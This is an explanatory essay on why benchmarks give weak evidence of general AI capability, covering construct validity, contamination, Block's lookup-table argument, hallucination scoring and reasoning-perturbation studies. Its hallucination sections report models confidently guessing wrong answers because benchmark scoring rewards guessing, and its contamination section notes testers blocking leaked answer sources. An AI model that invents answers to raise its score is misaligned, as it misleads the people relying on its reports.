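# Why it is hard to tell whether an AI system is generally capable

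## What would show that a system is generally capable?

An AI system is generally capable if it can do many different kinds of task well. A chess program or a program that reads mammograms has only a narrow skill. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models, programs that developers train on huge amounts of text. One such model can translate, write software, summarise a contract and solve physics problems, so people ask how far its abilities extend.

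Researchers mostly approach the question with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, consists of school maths word problems, and an answer counts as right if it exactly matches the stored one. Other benchmarks set longer tasks and usually test an agent, which is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. The agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold.

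A high score on any of these tests is evidence of something, but people easily confuse four different things: access to knowledge, the ability to reason, the ability to complete a whole task, and the ability to do so reliably without help.

### One assignment, four abilities

Suppose a maker of commercial ovens asks a consultancy for a ten-page report on the Polish market, with a source for every figure, by Friday. The consultancy gives the job to an AI system.

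The system needs facts, such as sales figures, safety rules and the names of distributors. A large language model learns many of these in training, can search for the rest, and reads trade journals faster than any analyst. Suppose one source puts the market at €40 million a year and another at €65 million, because the higher figure includes installation and repairs. A system with excellent access to knowledge could quote both numbers on different pages, or average them, without ever working out why they differ.

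Explaining why two market estimates differ takes reasoning, and a model may do it perfectly when someone puts the figures side by side and asks. AI models have by now proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, so this should be within their ability. On the real assignment, nobody asks the question. The system has to notice the mismatch itself, choose one definition of the market and keep to it for ten pages, open every link to check that the cited page contains the figure, and notice on Friday morning that the section on distributors is still missing. Many failures at this stage look like success at a glance. Lydia Chilton, a computer scientist at Columbia University, makes the same distinction with a smaller task in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?* She says a model can write a cold email that sounds like a good one, but that doesn't show whether the email got a reply.

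One complete and correct report doesn't show that the system is reliable. If the consultancy orders forty reports a year and nine in ten are sound, about four clients get a bad one, and someone has to check all forty because nobody can tell in advance which four are bad. Autonomy, which is how much of a task a system completes without human help, also matters. If an analyst had to log in to a database, point out the missing section and restart the system after it stalled, the analyst did part of the work.

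A system can also complete a task dependably and without help while doing no reasoning, as a script does when it pulls the same table from the same database every month. The script is not generally capable, because it does only one thing. To show general capability, testers need evidence that a system dependably completes many kinds of task. Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that tasks combine freely (one could ask for the solution to an equation as a Latin poem), so no tester can try every combination. The number of samples needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. Testers therefore have to use the results they have to infer how a system would do on other tasks.

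Showing that a system is generally capable requires separating its performance, which is its score on a particular test, from its capability, which is what it can do under suitable conditions. Burden writes the performance of a system π on one instance μ of a task as ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)], where R is the response to be scored on one attempt and E is the expected value over attempts. A benchmark typically averages these values over whatever instances its makers chose. In Burden's running example, a tester can report that a system solved 80% of a set of mazes, but that number will rise if the tester swaps in smaller mazes. The largest maze that the system solves reliably is much closer to a capability, because it should not change with the mix of mazes. A similar measure is much harder to obtain for market reports, because nobody knows which property of the task corresponds to maze size.

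### Why exams work for people

Employers and universities face a similar problem with applicants, and they use exams. A two-hour paper tests only a small part of what a job requires, but it is a fair proxy, partly because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) summarises more than a century of findings that people who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others, even very different ones. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed data from more than 400 studies and found in each a general component that accounted for around 40% of the differences between people, sometimes more. Test scores also correlate moderately with how well people learn and perform a job. The cause of this pattern is unknown, but employers can use exams without knowing it, because a good mark in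 one thing still makes ability in another more likely.

Exams also rely on what all candidates share. Someone who passes an accountancy exam has eyes and hands, remembers what the client said yesterday, and knows that a report with a blank page in the middle is unfinished. The exam doesn't test any of this, because questions that everyone gets right would not tell candidates apart.

### Why exams are weaker evidence about machines

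People design human tests to distinguish between human beings, so they take the basic features of human intelligence for granted. Ernest Davis argues in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that testers cannot assume a machine has these features. A program may arrive at the same answers by another route and have gaps that no human candidate has.

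Davis's examples date from around 2020. A program that could answer an exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts might fail on whether one can fold a watermelon, a question that isn't on any exam. A champion Go program could play on a board of 19 by 19 lines but not on one of 20 by 20, a change that a beginner might not notice. Google's search engine could name the largest US state and give the population of Alaska, but could not answer a question that combined the two. People who have two skills can normally use them together in one task.

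Davis draws four cautions from such cases. Exam setters calibrate difficulty for people, and that calibration does not carry over to programs. Changes in format that a person would hardly notice can make a program perform worse. Programs may completely lack abilities that exams don't test, such as common sense or a willingness to answer "I don't know". They also sometimes make grotesque errors that are too rare to show up in a controlled test but serious enough to cause a disaster in use.

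Those particular failures are now out of date, but recent work supports the caution about difficulty. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports how ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did on three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker finds the missing figure in a grid of patterns. People average about 81% on the picture version, but a small pilot group scored only 43 to 44% on a version made of symbol strings. The models tended to do better with text. In another test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens, and people struggled most to remember which boxes they had opened. The models could see the full record of moves, yet several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1 when text accompanied the picture. Only eleven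 people took the box test, so the human figures are rough, but people and models clearly found different things hard.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state the requirement formally. In the standard model of a psychological test, the score on question *i* is

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait that the test is after, λ_i is how strongly the question reflects the trait, α_i is a baseline for the question and ε_i is noise. Test makers estimate these values from samples of people. Before they carry the test over to a new group *g*, they need to show measurement invariance, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y): at any given level of the trait, members of the group have the same distribution of scores as everyone else. Without it, equal marks need not mean equal ability. Sühr and colleagues compare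 the mistake to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show zero, and nobody concludes that the robot is dead.

Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores. A model that does well on one test is therefore more likely to do well on another, as is true of people. But the parallel with people is weaker than this suggests, because release date explains about half of the variance in that component (R² = 0.505), so a good part of the pattern is newer models doing better across the board. The correlations also link tests only to other tests, whereas the case for human exams rests on evidence linking tests to jobs.

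Correlations also don't show that an AI system has the common sense that exams assume in people. Researchers have built benchmarks for common sense, but *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found insufficient evidence that scores on them predict results on other tasks beyond what a model's broader capability already explains. The paper covered few models, which limits that finding.

### Construct validity

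In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates what a tester can observe directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, from the construct, an abstract ability such as mathematical reasoning. Inferring the ability from the accuracy requires an argument, which is easy to skip when the ability has a familiar name. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) observes that people who hear that a machine can "reason" take the word as they would for a person and infer that the machine has related abilities too. Specialists at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system.

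In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark makers supply the argument. They started with 46,114 papers published no later than 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and human reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these papers using the same questions: what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them, and what its makers concluded.

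Nearly every paper had a weakness. Most defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. 12.3% took all their items from conveniently available datasets, and another 27.0% took some of them that way. This can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, an exam that forbids calculators has numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a model's success on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't be sure whether a narrow lead is luck. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

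The review can miss benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Neither problem would explain the low figure for statistical tests.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) later examined the same problem using the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" benchmarks measure different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often they did not. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues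 acknowledge that one dominant general ability might drive scores on many benchmarks, and their analysis does not remove that ability's effect. Even so, the consultancy with the oven report could not rely on benchmark labels to judge whether a model is better at finding market figures or at reconciling them. The study also excluded every task that takes more than one exchange, so its rankings do not show which model would finish the report.

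### Who needs the answer, and what mistakes cost

Zhu notes that public rankings by benchmark score already inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Governments are also working on the measurement problem through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union. The network produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers, and expects businesses and governments to need such testers when they decide how to adopt AI.

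Overrating a system leads to misplaced trust. A consultancy that sees an expert-level exam score and sends out the system's report unread may lose a client. Burden worries about the same mistake in safety-critical work, where undue confidence can lead people to use an unsuitable system and cause harm. Overrating systems seems to be common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that standardised benchmarks often overestimate how useful systems are in real settings, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they reliably do in real tasks.

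Underrating a system can also do harm, because a firm may pass over a useful tool and a government may miss a danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results depend so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. A system that botches the oven report under default settings might do equally demanding research for an attacker who gives it better instructions and tools. Testers try to guard against this with elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and budgets that bring out a model's best performance. The international network warns that without elicitation, testers can miss abilities that a model does not display by default.

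The consultancy and a safety regulator therefore need different measurements of the same system. The consultancy wants to know how well the system usually does on ordinary assignments, with the firm's current staff and software. The regulator needs to know the most that a determined user could get out of the system, even if that takes many attempts.

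## What do vast knowledge and fast reading and writing prove?

A large language model can produce a fact from its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training, or it can look the fact up while it works, by searching the web or opening a file. The two kinds of fact look alike in a finished market report, but a figure from the weights may be out of date or garbled, with no page to check it against, while a figure the model looked up is only as reliable as the source it picked.

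### Tests of recall

To measure stored knowledge, testers switch off search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. Nobody could reason their way to that number, so a right answer shows that the model has it stored. A wrong answer shows less, because the model may have the fact stored but fail to produce it when the question is worded that way.

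With search switched on, the score also depends on whether the model writes a useful query, chooses a sound source and reads it correctly. Jackson and colleagues point out that stored knowledge still helps, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym will search for it badly. Web access alone isn't enough for people either. The list of benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of the same test, includes human results for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Experts with PhDs got 65% right, while skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could use the web.

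MMLU, the standard knowledge test of the early 2020s, is now mostly of historical interest. Released in 2020, it has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so blind guessing earns about 25%. According to Scale Labs, the best models now match or exceed people on MMLU, and its scores are no longer a strong signal of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists even MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, under "legacy" tests. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks more than 4,000 short factual questions without giving any options.

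Scale and the Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam as a replacement. It has 2,500 questions from many academic fields, each with a known answer that a quick search won't turn up. At launch, OpenAI's o1 led with 8.3%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026, and puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

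That comparison nearly separates what a single model has stored from what it can look up, but the tools included running code as well as searching, so search may not explain the whole 7.9-point gap. Because a model could find the exam's answers on the open web, the testers also had to block websites known to discuss the exam, and they had a second model check the transcripts for copied answers.

Artificial Analysis has since moved Humanity's Last Exam to its legacy list too. Its current index uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half labelled knowledge and half reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that such labels often fail to predict how models rank, which is a reason not to rely on the split. In a passage quoted in a University of Sydney (2026) article, the exam's creators write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions,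 but would not alone suggest an ability to do research autonomously.

### Block's lookup table

A system might also do well on a test because someone stored the answers in it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that could use stored replies to hold any conversation of a given length without having any intelligence.

Block starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for, say, an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. But human judges are easy to fool, as Joseph Weizenbaum had shown with an imitation psychiatrist, a program of about two hundred lines that picked out words such as "father" and returned stock replies. Block therefore drops the judge and considers the stricter claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence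 of remarks.

Block then describes how the machine would be built. A person can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite. A large team goes through them and keeps every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. Block suggests that the team write that party's lines as his Aunt Bertha might have spoken them. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After each further remark, it picks again from the conversations that match the whole exchange so far, until the hour is up.

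Such a machine responds sensibly to anything anyone types. Yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He concludes that the capacity to give sensible responses is not enough for intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces them. He still allows that Martians with inner workings very different from ours could be intelligent. He rules out only some kinds of process, including looking up stored replies.

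The obvious objection is the machine's size, which Block calculates himself. He assumes 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A tree with one prepared reply to each remark is much smaller, because only the other party's fifty sentences branch, but it still has about 10^750 branches. By comparison, a language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015).

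If the table can't exist, any real system that keeps up an open-ended conversation must compress what it learned into a space far smaller than the list of possible conversations, and generalise from that to remarks nobody prepared it for.

Block replies that he doesn't need a machine that anyone could build. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He also considers an amendment based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. The amended definition would require the system to respond sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition has already accepted his point, because the condition concerns the process inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes that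 he established this point, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Whether a lookup table is a practical worry depends on the size of the test. A table could never cover open conversation, but it could easily cover a fixed exam. The short answers to all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam would fit on an old floppy disk. A high score on published questions could therefore come from pure lookup, and testers need private questions to rule that out. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), and their averages differed by only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100, so stored answer keys do not explain those results.

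Showing that a system generalises doesn't show how well it generalises. Block suspects that a modest tree of stored replies plus a set of tricks like Weizenbaum's could match most human performances, since people in a long test get bored, misread sentences and ramble. The size argument rules out a complete table, but not a large collection of shallow rules that work on familiar material and fail elsewhere.

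Generalisation also helps least on recall tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. No pattern links a person's name to their birthday, so a model has either learned the date or it hasn't. According to the paper's analysis, after the first stage of training, the share of such facts on which a model gives false answers should be at least the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. A high score on obscure facts is therefore good evidence that a model has stored many facts, but very little evidence of anything else.

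### Knowing what one does not know

Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can know many answers and still be bad at recognising when it doesn't have one. In the oven report, an analyst would lose perhaps ten minutes to a gap marked "no figure found", but an invented figure might go to the client.

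Most benchmarks hide this difference because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average, but it also gives an average of 30 false answers.

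Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model, in the instructions, how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0 this is ordinary scoring. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The same imaginary model would fare as follows:

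| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Letting a model search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the model can still gain points by guessing when its search fails.

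The arithmetic is correct. Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that models make things up partly because developers optimise them for tests scored this way. That is plausible, but the review of benchmarks shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of the guessing it causes.

AA-Omniscience does penalise wrong answers. Its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and the net score is

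100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where *c* counts correct answers, *i* incorrect ones, *p* partially correct ones and *a* abstentions. One wrong answer cancels one right answer, which matches the threshold of 0.5 in the table above. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*). This is easy to misread. A rate of 81% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to get right, and not that 81% of its answers were false.

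When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which gave it a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had an accuracy of only 16% but scored higher, at about −6, because its hallucination rate was only 26%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored zero and come fourth, a limitation that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The net score therefore has to be read together with accuracy.

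General ability didn't reliably predict these results. MiniMax M2 did well on an index of ten other benchmarks but badly on this one, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse.

Scores have risen a great deal since. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. These scores are from an edition from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so confidently making up answers is evidently not a fixed trait of language models.

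How these models rank at handling the limits of their knowledge depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Under ordinary scoring, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by about nine points. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, the same answers would score roughly −130 for Fable 5.1 and above zero for Carbon, although Fable 5.1 might abstain more often if its instructions stated that penalty. Developers can also release a new version of a model that abstains more or less often than the last. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, by less than the margin of error, but counting only right answers would have shown an improvement.

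All of this concerns single questions with short answers. Recognizing a wrong track halfway through a long assignment is a matter of reliability, and a model could be bad at it even if it does well on questions like the one about coal coke.

### Speed and volume

Models read and write much faster than people, and agents often finish whole tasks faster too. METR is a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents typically work at several times the speed of human experts on tasks they complete successfully. This is partly because agents take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error, and they need to look up fewer things.

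The words "that they complete successfully" matter because failures reduce the value of speed. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes over a job that takes a person two hours, and gets it right half the time. Someone then needs 30 minutes to check the result, and two hours to redo the job if it is wrong, which adds an average of 60 minutes. On average the work takes 20 + 30 + 60 = 110 minutes, against 120 without the agent. The agent is six times as fast as the person but saves only ten minutes. A quick automatic check would make the gain much larger, so the value of speed depends heavily on how long it takes to find the failures.

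A fast system can also do so much work that it seems capable of long tasks. An agent that solves a thousand maths problems overnight, each of which would take a person an hour, has done about six months of human work. METR does not count this as a 1,000-hour task, because it is a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same goes for finding one sentence in ten million words of text, because a thousand people could each read a share without needing to know what the others had read.

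METR gives debugging a complex system as an example of a task that really is long. Each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried, so a second worker can't start in the middle. When the parts of a task depend on one another like this, the worker has to carry decisions forward and notice when a new finding undermines an old one. Independent parts don't require this, because a mistake in one leaves the others intact and the worker can forget each problem after solving it.

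Most real assignments mix the two. For the oven report, an agent could usefully summarise two hundred articles from Polish trade journals in ten minutes by working in parallel. But if one article shows that the official sales figures leave out ovens sold with installation, someone has to revise the market definition, the growth rate and the conclusion. Summarising another two thousand articles would not show that the agent can make those revisions.

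A large volume of output is evidence of sustained work when the system organises that work itself. Suppose an agent divides a large project into parts, assigns them to copies of itself, finds where the results conflict and combines them. The parts may be independent of each other, but dividing the project and combining the results takes a series of steps that depend on earlier ones. When a tester supplies a thousand ready-made problems, the tester has already done that organising.

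### The missing discoveries

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has used language models' vast knowledge as an argument against their being generally capable. Since 2023 he has asked his guests, in roughly these terms, why models that had memorised a large part of what people have written down had made no discoveries. Even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much, he argues, would have made some by noticing connections, for instance that a drug described in one journal ought to relieve a disease described in another. He concludes that the models must lack something that people have, and that the more they know, the more serious the lack must be.

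The premise no longer holds in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two of the year's results. One is AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Newer systems produced these results, so Patel may still have been right about the models of 2023. But one can no longer argue that language models as such are incapable of discovery.

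The remaining part of the argument is about noticing a connection without being told to look for one. Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis long before any model worked on it, and a program can check a proof. Patel's imaginary scholar has neither a stated question nor a program to check the answer. Nobody has told the scholar which drug to think about, and the scholar has to notice the connection among everything else in memory. Solving a famous open problem shows that a system can find an answer no one had, but it is weaker evidence that the system would have thought of the question.

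The imaginary scholar would also probably do worse than Patel supposes. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. A person who spent one second on each pair would need almost 16,000 years, so someone relying on memory alone would find very few of the useful ones. People who make such connections have some sense of which pairs are worth considering, and they usually developed it by working on problems in the field while they acquired the knowledge. Wide knowledge in a person is therefore a sign of other abilities, much as a good exam mark is. A language model can acquire the knowledge from text without working on such problems, so its knowledge and any lack of discoveries don't mean quite what they would in a person.

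Comparing pairs, however, is work that can be split up, so a model's speed is a real advantage. A laboratory could have thousands of copies of a model compare papers on drugs with papers on diseases. The obstacle in medicine comes afterwards, because a promising link is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, and trials take years. A shortage of AI-discovered cures could therefore reflect a lack of insight, a lack of people asking, or the time that testing takes. A fairer check would give a model only the literature from before a known discovery, ask for promising links without naming the disease, and count the false leads as well as the hits. False leads matter because if a model proposed 10,000 treatments and only one worked, the laboratory would still have to do most of the work of finding it.

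## What does a high score on a reasoning test prove?

A high score on a reasoning test does not show how a model reached its answers. The test is meant to measure more than recall, so it sets problems that a model can solve from the information given. But a model can also get the right answer by remembering it or by matching the problem to a familiar pattern, and it gets the same score as if it had worked the answer out.

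A correct answer to a reasoning puzzle doesn't show how the solver reached it. In one old puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for the farmer and one of them. The farmer can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage, because the first will eat the second. Someone who has seen the puzzle may recall the answer, which takes seven crossings and starts with the goat. Someone who has seen a version with a fox, a hen and a sack of grain can reuse that answer with the names changed. Someone who has seen neither can try each crossing and reject any that leaves a bad pair behind. To tell these solvers apart, a tester could enlarge the boat so that it holds everything at once. One crossing is then enough, but a solver who carelessly reuses the familiar answer will still say seven.

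Pattern matching is a legitimate way to solve problems. Doctors and chess players routinely use it, and a model with a pattern general enough to cover every river-crossing puzzle would be reasoning for most practical purposes. The important question is how much a problem can differ from familiar cases before the model's method stops working.

### Contamination

Recall is the easiest of these to get by accident. Developers collect training text from all over the web, where most benchmarks are also available, so test questions or their answers can end up in a model's training data. This problem is called contamination. Ananya notes in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP, in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination because developers keep much of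 their training data secret.

A little algebra shows how much contamination can distort a score. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *a* of the rest. Its score is

S = c + (1 − c) · a

Suppose a model scores 80% on the published questions and 60% on new ones of equal difficulty. Let *c* be the share of published questions whose answers it has memorized, and assume it does as well on the rest as on the new ones. Then *c* = (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so a gap of twenty points would mean that the model had memorized half the answers.

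A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test. This finds copies but misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a check that uses the order of the questions. That order is arbitrary in most benchmark files, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If it assigns the published order a higher probability than almost every shuffle, it was very likely trained on the file. The check requires the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

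The most direct way to check for contamination is to write new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models on about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops. The strongest models of the time had almost no drop, so although contamination had inflated some scores, it didn't explain why they did well.

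Keeping the test questions private doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can become familiar with a test's format. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that makes puzzles from coloured grids, noticed this in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model each grid as digits and never mentioned colours, yet its working correctly referred to 3 as green. Its training data evidently included many such puzzles, even if it didn't include these.

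### Same logic, different surface

Researchers can also change a familiar problem's wording, numbers or conventions so that a recalled answer is wrong but the same reasoning still works.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues built eleven pairs of tasks of this kind for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One task in each pair followed the usual conventions and the other changed one of them. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 to carry, and with that 1 the next column also adds up to nine. Another pair used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, and a third used a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2. They also checked separately whether each model was taking the changed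 rule into account, since a model that ignored the words "base 9" would give the wrong answer even if it could add in base 9.

The models did substantially worse on the changed tasks, even where they had clearly understood the rule, which is hard to explain if they had a fully general method of addition. But they mostly still did better than chance, which pure recitation can't explain. A model that recited base-10 sums would get almost nothing right in base 9. The gap by itself doesn't show that the models were working differently from people, because a person who has added in base 10 since childhood would also make more mistakes in base 9.

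*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) used smaller changes. Researchers at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test. If a model understands that a problem requires adding two amounts and doubling a third, it shouldn't matter whether the first two amounts are 44 and 58 or 31 and 72.

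Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Scores also varied from version to version, by more than 12 points for the small model Gemma 2 9B. Chance can account for this variation. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error on 100 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such tests could easily be 15 points apart.

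Two other results are harder to explain by chance. When the researchers added two more relevant clauses to the problems, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 91.7% to 72.4%. They also added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Such remarks lowered the weakest models' scores by up to 65 points and lowered the score of o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, by 17.5. Nearly every number in a school maths problem has a use, so a model that has learned to use every number will do well on the original problems and badly on these.

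Other early studies found similar shortcuts. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Ananya describes, tests common sense by having a model decide what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a tree falls on a roof and "it" has to be repaired, and the model must choose between the tree and the roof. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can get the answer from word statistics. When researchers scrambled such sentences until no person could be expected to answer, the model RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3 on nearly all multiplication problems of up to four digits by two digits. It was almost perfect on problems it had seen in training but did poorly on new ones, and some of its correct answers came with incorrect working.

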